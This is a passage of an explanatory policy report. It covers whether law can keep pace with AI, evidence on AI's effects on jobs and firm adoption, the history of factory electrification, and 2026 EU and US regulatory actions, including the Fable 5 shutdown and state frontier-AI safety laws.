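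The sociologists' objection still allows people to say that the law lags, but it means they should name the purpose the law is failing to serve. That is easy when workers are dying in preventable accidents. It is harder when software replaces some clerks and makes a service cheaper for everyone else, because people disagree about whether the law should protect those jobs.

### What would faster lawmaking cure?

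Bennett Moses argues that complaints about legal lag mix up four different problems: a need for new rules, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that have become obsolete. Faster lawmaking helps with some of these much more than with others.

The case for a faster legislature is strongest when new rules are needed. By 1890 railways could buy brakes and automatic couplers that would protect their workers, but only 16,287 of that year's 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes, and only about a third had automatic couplers. Railways had little reason to spend the money while the law let them argue that workers had accepted the risks of the job. In 1893 Congress required the equipment and took this defence away from railways that did not install it. An earlier statute would probably have saved lives, since the equipment was already available.

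Uncertainty is harder to prevent. A divorcing Tennessee couple disagreed about what to do with embryos they had frozen during fertility treatment. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave custody to the wife. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither people nor property, and weighed each parent's interests. A statute could have settled the question, but only if somebody had thought of it in advance. Similarly, a lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to ask whether "mother" meant the woman who gave birth or the woman who supplied the egg. Once a question arises, an agency may be able to resolve it faster than a court. U.S. agencies have less power to do this than when Bennett Moses was writing, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

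Courts can sometimes fix a rule that covers too much or too little, but sometimes a legislature has to do it. American courts used to accept a business record as evidence, without calling its author as a witness, only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. When companies moved their accounts to computers, which constantly update records and discard the original, many courts changed the rule to admit printouts. By contrast, the Americans with Disabilities Act, as the law stood in 2007, protected workers with a present disability but probably not healthy workers whose employers learned from a genetic test that they might fall ill later. The Supreme Court had read the statute narrowly, so these workers needed Congress to act.

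A law becomes obsolete when the facts that justified it change. Before the US Radio Act of 1927, stations often interfered with each other, and the only technical solution was to give each its own frequency. Techniques dating back to the 1940s allow several transmitters to share a frequency. Regulators have since opened more of the spectrum to shared use. Some scholars want them to go further, while others argue that private ownership is still the best system. A faster legislature could repeal an obsolete law sooner, but its members would first have to agree that the law was obsolete.

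A law passed quickly can also fail to cover the next technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tapes. People soon began copying music over the internet instead, which the law did not cover. Legislators often try to avoid this problem by writing "technology neutral" laws, which describe a goal instead of a device. A law might require cars to stop within a certain distance instead of requiring a particular kind of brake. But this would still rule out a safe future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Bennett Moses points out that only a law as general as "act so as to preserve human life" would cover every possible invention, and it would be too vague to change how anyone builds a car. She concludes that no drafting technique can make the law future-proof, and that agencies, courts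 and law reform bodies have to keep adapting it.

### The case against hurrying

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues that quick lawmaking is often a greater danger than slow lawmaking. From the printing press to ChatGPT, he writes, people have marveled at a new technology, come to fear it and then demanded laws against it. He argues that lawmakers cannot know enough about a new technology to write good rules for it, and that the largest companies have the most influence over those rules. He also thinks the general law of fraud, contract and negligence already covers most of the harm. Dickinson accepts that detailed rules are hard to update, but unlike most people who say so, he concludes that legislatures should write fewer of them and leave courts to apply broad standards, such as reasonableness, to new facts.

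His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into sensitive systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically any computer with an internet connection. As computers became part of everyday life, the statute could plausibly be read to make it a crime to check personal email at work against an employer's policy. Federal courts disagreed about this for years. The Supreme Court finally decided the question in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. It ruled six to three that people do not break this law by misusing information they are allowed to see.

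The example supports Dickinson's warning about specific statutes, but it doesn't show that slowness is harmless. The law did damage for so long partly because neither Congress nor the courts corrected it promptly. The history of industrial accidents also poses a problem for his argument, because the general law of negligence failed injured American workers for decades until legislatures replaced it with workmen's compensation.

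Whether it is worse to regulate too soon or too late depends partly on which mistake is easier to correct. Crootof and Ard argue that when regulators wrongly treat a safe technology as dangerous, its makers have the motive and often the money to prove them wrong, whereas the victims of a dangerous technology wrongly treated as safe may be scattered and poorly organised. This favours acting early against serious or irreversible harms, although they recognise that caution can also harm people, such as patients who die waiting for a new cancer drug. Dickinson reasonably objects that large companies may not want to correct a bad rule if it hurts their smaller rivals more. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

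### What remains of the claim

The pacing problem is better supported as a claim about certain legal responses than about law as a whole. People may wait many years for protection when a technology makes a new kind of harm possible, existing law does not cover it, and the remedy requires legislation or a fiercely contested agency rule. The evidence does not show that these waits are generally getting longer.

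The pacing problem can get worse even if rules take no longer to make. If an important rule takes seven years, the harm done in the meantime depends on how widely people use the technology. When a technology takes four decades to reach most workplaces, the rule arrives while most people are still unaffected, but if it takes only five years, the rule arrives after the change is over. How serious the problem is for AI therefore depends less on how fast the models improve than on how fast firms and workers adopt them.

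## How fast is AI changing the economy, and how fast do firms adapt?

AI models, firms' use of them, and jobs and output can all change at different speeds. In late 2026, the models are improving faster than they were a year ago. Their use is spreading quickly, though much of it is shallow. Employment has changed measurably for only a few groups, mainly young people looking for a first office job.

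### What the models can do

The best evidence on how fast AI models are improving comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

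Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many standard tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to researchers' use of AI.

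The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other labs. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026), arguing that the details could show other developers how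 to go faster.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that large gains on individual tasks can translate into smaller gains for a whole organisation. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, started instead from a measured increase in code. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of research. Using his models, Kwa estimated that a researcher's total output had more than doubled.

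Speeding up part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. If AI does a share p of a job s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If p is one half and s is eight, the job goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even if AI did its half instantly, the job would go only twice as fast. People can beat this limit by shifting towards work that AI does well, but the extra work may be worth less, since it may include tasks that were not worth doing before. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI users.

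### How widely firms use them

Official surveys show fast growth from a low base. In September 2023, the US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, and by the autumn of 2025 about 10% did. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which raised the reported share to roughly 17% or 18%. Its latest figures, 37% for large firms and 20% for small ones, also come from this broader question, so comparing them with the 2023 figure overstates the growth. In the European Union, Eurostat found that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania.

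Surveys of executives give much higher rates of AI use. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and around 70% of their firms used AI. Yet the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and more than 80% of the firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. The share of firms that use AI is a poor guide to how much firms have changed, because a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt a department around AI or bought a few chatbot subscriptions.

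Spending on AI suggests a faster pace. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Customers probably wouldn't increase their spending this quickly on tools they rarely use. But much of the growth could come from a few heavy users, such as software companies, with most other firms changing little.

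Customer support was one of the first kinds of office work to adopt AI. A report by Cresta, which sells AI to call centres, found that AI alone resolves only 9% of support conversations, while people and AI together handle 76% (cited in ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'*, 2026). Cresta has little reason to understate what such tools do, so the low figure is more credible than a high one would have been.

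### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper sorts occupations into quintiles by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

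They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed quintile, it rose by about 4%.

The 19% gap concerns workers aged 22 to 25. Between 2022 and 2026, their number fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others. The 19% is therefore neither the share of young workers who lost their jobs nor the fall in employment in exposed jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%.

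This gap has widened since July 2025, when it was 15% by the same measure. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose those jobs more often than before. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and base pay has changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment has been flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the task themselves.

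Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and their tests do not rule out other explanations. Without controls, employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to about 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may therefore have hurt young graduates. But AI may be what hurt them, because it is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

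Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. But by November 2022, exposed jobs had returned to about their earlier relative position, so the later decline was not just a return to normal. A general hiring freeze could also have caused the gap, since it hurts people who have no job yet more than people who do. The gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree, so it is harder to attribute to graduates starting work later. The pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. The gap is probably real, but its size and cause remain uncertain.

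### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centres

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, which a former US commerce secretary co-founded. The report covers more than young workers. It found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report also attributes the missing jobs to hires that firms never made. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026.

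The fall of 700,000 is firmer evidence than the shortfall of 1.5 million, because the larger number depends on assuming that growth from 2005 to 2019 would have continued. The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it. According to Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), finance, information and business services have shed workers since late 2022 while their output has kept growing. Successful automation would produce this pattern, but so would firms hiring too many people in 2021 and then finding they could manage without them.

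Call centres are a better test because AI chatbots do much the same work as call-centre staff. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. Goldman Sachs estimates much larger shortfalls, according to Republic World's *AI Is Killing White-Collar Jobs First*, with call-centre employment 39% below trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. The results are compatible because Goldman compares employment in richer countries with a projected trend, while Revelio compares worldwide employment with a past peak.

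The Philippines shows that AI need not have the same effect everywhere. According to Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, the country's call-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. AI can make these firms cheaper and win them new clients, even if each client needs fewer people. Punongbayan also cites a study in which AI help raised the productivity of support staff by 15%, with the biggest gains for beginners. Those gains can coexist with the fall in junior hiring, because a firm with a fixed number of calls to answer needs fewer beginners if each of them answers more.

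Workers who leave call centres often earn less in their next job. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. If all of these people found work, total employment would not fall, even though some of them were paid less.

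### Why other studies find almost nothing

Other good studies find little or no effect. Yale University's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear relationship in June 2026 between AI usage and changes in American employment or unemployment. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) used better data on individual workers, linking a survey of about 25,000 Danes in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

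Much of the disagreement comes from the studies observing different people. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is therefore only about 1% of all jobs in the sample, which a study of total employment could easily miss. The Danish study mainly followed people who already had jobs, while the American gap comes from people whom firms did not hire. The Danish finding on pay also agrees with the American study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment had changed but base pay had not.

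Timing also explains some, but not all, of the difference between the Danish and American results. The Danish records stop in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use, and the American gap has grown since then. If the education control removes a false effect and not a real one, the American results move a good deal closer to the Danish ones.

Employers' statements about their own decisions can't settle how far AI is responsible for job cuts. Garrett's *The Barrel-Shaped Workforce* cites a survey of 1,001 British businesses, which found that 36% had cut entry-level roles in the past year and that about six in ten of the largest blamed AI and automation for reducing the jobs available. But the head of Yale's Budget Lab suspects that some chief executives blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway because of tariffs or interest rates, according to Observer's *Barclays’ A.I. Bet Signals a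 New Era for Corporate Hiring* (2026). Barclays' chief executive described AI as only "the icing on the cake" when the bank announced in October 2026 that it would cut about 5,000 jobs.

### How factories took up electricity

The gap between what AI can do and what most firms have done with it has a well-known precedent in the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and the large productivity gains came in the following decade.

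Factory owners had good reasons to wait. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Builders built factories several storeys high to keep the machines near the engine, and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the shaft. Many owners who first bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts. This saved some fuel, but the factory's layout and the work stayed the same.

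The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order materials moved through the factory, put up cheap single-storey buildings with better light, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. To do this they had to replace buildings that still worked and find architects, engineers and managers who understood the new design. Power also had to become cheap and reliable enough to buy from a utility. David found that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

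This history shows that a useful technology can take forty years to pay off, though others may be faster. A firm that wants an AI model already has computers and an internet connection, so it can start using one within minutes. The comparison is closer after that, because a company that gives its clerks a chatbot but keeps its forms, approvals and departments has done roughly what a factory owner did by attaching an electric motor to the old shaft.

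### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also makes a new technology look worse at first. Firms invest money and time in new procedures, staff training and better data, but national accounts include the costs and leave out most of the assets they create. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) named *The Productivity J-Curve*.

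Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and because the firm still employs 100 people, its measured productivity falls by 10%. When the redesign is complete, all 100 return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 28% above its low point, but that exaggerates the improvement because part of the gain came from the ten employees' earlier work, which wasn't counted as output.

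Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity in 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if the accounts had included the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software. For AI, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and colleagues, 2025) found that productivity fell in factories that had adopted it by 2021, mostly before chatbots arrived. The fall was greater in older firms, partly because some of them dropped management practices that had worked well. Early adopters later grew faster than their competitors.

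The J-curve has a weakness as an argument about the future, because a dip in productivity could equally mean that firms are investing in a great improvement or wasting their money. To tell the difference, researchers have to find evidence of the investment itself or wait to see whether productivity rises. The executives in the *Firm Data on AI* survey expected productivity to rise by only 1.4% in three years, far below what some of AI's promoters predict.

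### Training, trust and liability

Firms also have to train people. Employers in the World Economic Forum's latest survey expect AI to reach 79% of roles by 2032, according to IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026). They estimate that 64 of every 100 workers will need training by then, and that 14 of them are unlikely to get it, up from 11 in the 2025 survey. More than half expect the training to take at least six months. These are forecasts, not measurements, but employers are probably not too pessimistic about their own training plans.

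Access to AI can also be uneven within a firm. At one of Garrett's meetings of personnel managers, a leader described giving the secure version of an AI tool to any of several thousand employees who asked for it. This was quick and looked fair, but it favoured people with confidence and a helpful manager. A British survey that Garrett cites found that 47% of employees earning more than £55,000 often or always received formal AI training, compared with 16% of those earning £15,000 or less.

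In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Pethokoukis (2026) doubts that a new record for how long models can work alone will persuade companies to hand over control. Companies have legal reasons to hesitate. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but a system that makes one such mistake may repeat it with thousands of customers. Firms therefore pay people to check its work, which takes time and reduces the savings.

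### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on obstacles like these. By calling AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it will change the economy as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through decisions that people and institutions make. They count both of those as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They separate the process into four steps. Researchers invent a new method, such as a better kind of model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms decide to use those products. Finally, use spreads through the economy as organisations, laws and habits change around it.

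Each step takes its own time, so faster invention does not speed up the whole sequence equally. Products must become reliable, which may take years of real-world experience in a hospital or a car. Passing the bar exam shows that a model can answer exam questions, but most of a lawyer's work is something else. People also learn slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI changes the economy only through organisations that adapt slowly, the economy cannot change much faster than they do.

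In November 2025 they clarified the limits of their argument in a statement of common ground with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong" artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can do, including in unfamiliar situations. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if developers built and deployed it in the near future. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether and when that will happen. METR's findings are relevant because AI that speeds up its own development could bring such a system sooner, but they do not show that a bank or a hospital can reorganise any faster.

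The evidence up to late 2026 mostly fits the argument in "AI as Normal Technology". Capabilities have advanced very quickly, while total employment and reported productivity have changed little. But the argument covers firms more than governments. Slow firms limit how fast AI spreads, yet they may still reorganise before a legislature or an agency has finished an important rule. The paper therefore gives reason to think a sudden transformation is less likely, but it doesn't show that public institutions will keep up.

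### Will agents need less reorganisation?

Some people expect AI agents to avoid the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity. An agent can read the same emails, open the same programs and follow the same instructions as an employee. If an agent can take over a job unchanged, the firm does not need to redesign the work first.

The customer support figures suggest this is only partly right. Most conversations still need a person, so a call centre has to decide which calls AI should take, when it should hand one over and who should check the result. AI agents may solve some of these problems as they improve, and the share of conversations that AI resolves alone, now 9%, could rise quickly. But the history of electricity suggests that firms get only part of the benefit of a new technology when they use it in an old process.

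The reply is stronger about jobs than about productivity. A firm must reorganise to get the most out of AI, but it can stop hiring beginners without reorganising anything. The human resources managers at Garrett's meetings described tools that took over junior tasks, and intakes that firms had paused while they worked out what AI would change. They did not describe any decision to stop hiring young people. Slow organisations may therefore protect people who already have jobs much better than people looking for their first one, and that is the pattern in the American payroll data.

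### Can new firms replace slow ones?

New firms can also change an economy by taking customers from old ones, even if the old firms learn nothing. The history of electrification gives this some support. David observed that rapidly expanding industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, adopted electric drive fastest because they were building new factories anyway. In the *Firm Data on AI* survey, younger firms were also more likely to use AI.

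But replacing old firms with new ones takes time too. American firms less than a year old employ only about 2% of private-sector workers, and many of these firms soon fail. A new software company can find customers within months if its product is good and cheap, but a new bank needs a licence, capital and depositors who trust it. Parents also do not change their children's school whenever a better one opens. New firms will therefore probably make AI spread faster in software, advertising and online services than in medicine, banking or education. Economy-wide averages will hide this difference, and workers in the faster industries will have less time to prepare.

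### Slow change can still hurt

Even if AI spreads slowly, it does not follow that workers will be safe. The British Industrial Revolution took generations, and for much of that time ordinary workers gained little from it. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845. Allen compared output per worker with real wages, which are wages adjusted for prices:

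| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Output per worker grew by about 0.6% a year in the earlier period, which is slow by modern standards, and wages grew by about 0.2% a year. Allen argues that new machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so much of the gain went to its owners. The rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840. Owners reinvested part of their profits, and once enough capital had accumulated, wages rose along with output.

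Historians dispute how long and how severe the pause was. Gregory Clark's estimates of real wages rise faster than those Allen used, which would make it shorter or milder. Rapid population growth and the long wars with France also held wages down, so machines were not the only cause. There is no sign yet that AI has had a similar effect on pay, since neither the American nor the Danish study found one.

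The hand-loom weavers are a clearer case of harm from a machine that spread slowly. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but early versions worked badly, and Britain still had around 200,000 hand-loom weavers in the early 1830s. By then their pay had fallen by more than half from its peak. Parliament had decades to help them but did very little. Because the power loom replaced their work gradually, many weavers also stayed in a declining trade for years. For workers in general, Allen's figures imply that someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 55 when wages began to keep up with output.

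## Can governments respond in time?

Governments have acted on AI at different speeds. In June 2026 the United States government made a company withdraw two AI models within hours. In the same month the European Union postponed a central part of a law it had first proposed in 2021. Both actions concerned the safety and use of AI systems. Governments have been even slower to help people who lose work to AI.

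### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did not fit this scheme because the same model can write a poem or rank CVs. Negotiators added separate duties for general-purpose models and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties scheduled to start in stages.

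The high-risk rules were supposed to apply from August 2026. To comply, companies needed technical standards that would tell them how to show that a system was safe enough, and these were not ready. Companies and member states complained, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. These are the main dates now in force:

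| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
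| High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An employer's hiring software will come under the high-risk rules more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The postponement accounts for only 16 months of that. Most of the rest went on negotiating the law and then on the preparation time it allowed. A faster parliament would not have prevented the postponement, because the missing standards were for technical experts to write after the law had passed.

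The EU can also move quickly. It proposed and adopted the amending law in about seven months. The law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A narrow change with a fixed deadline is much easier to agree on than a new system of regulation, especially when it mostly gives companies more time.

Even on its original timetable, the Act would have done little about job losses. It regulates how employers use AI to choose between applicants, but it does not stop them from using AI instead of hiring people.

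### The United States in the summer of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House drafted an executive order that would let the government examine such models before release. President Trump was about to sign it in late May, and the heads of AI companies had been invited, but the White House abruptly called off the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change was that the government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

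The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers could then give the government early access to a covered model and help it choose "trusted partners", who would receive the model before the public. This part of the order explicitly did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

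Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a public model, and Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

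OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June, at the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch.

The government cleared a rival company's model about three months after Mythos was announced, which is very fast by the usual standards of regulation.

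### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that American AI companies now need a licence in practice, meaning permission they must obtain before acting. The framework may be formally voluntary, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. People who are usually wary of regulation were also critical. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), had argued when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary licensing, and saw the events of June as confirmation.

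The term was literally correct for Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's letter told the company that it needed an export licence to give foreigners access to the two models. OpenAI's case is less clear, because it agreed to a request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but the company also presented cooperation as the best route to a wider release. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic for hours to work with them. If this is true, the government tried persuasion first, but the account also suggests that a company could not safely refuse.

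Companies may be worse off under this arrangement than under an ordinary licensing law. A licensing law would normally specify which models need approval, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. It would also require an act of Congress. In an article written before the shutdown's effects were clear, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. In OpenAI's case, the administration made a request instead, which leaves little for a court to block.

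### What speed cost

The export-control order had a weak legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to nearly all foreigners everywhere. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not alone count as receiving it.

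The government's best reply is that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train their own models, so access gives away some of the technology. But the same rules exempt finished copies of ordinary software from this kind of control inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Eight days later, Anthropic regained access to its models by negotiating with the department.

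Secrecy was another drawback. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The government based its refusal partly on exemptions for classified information and internal deliberations.

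Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. A company could look up whether its encryption was strong enough to need a licence without learning how the government would assess it. Officials could likewise publish thresholds for AI while keeping their testing methods secret.

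The government also lacked experts. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the lack of preparation on officials who had dismissed the risks and called the resulting system "almost vibes-based". The small federal centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report carried by N+. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

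The shutdown may still have been justified. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But Anthropic said other public models could already do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. The government published no finding of its own, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown prevented any attacks.

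### What the states have done

While Congress debated, three states passed laws on frontier AI. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and California enacted its Transparency in Frontier AI Act that September, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to disclose how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits.

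The Illinois law passed 110–0 in the state's House and 52–5 in its Senate, MeriTalk reported. Even with that support, it will take effect slowly. Some disclosure duties and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

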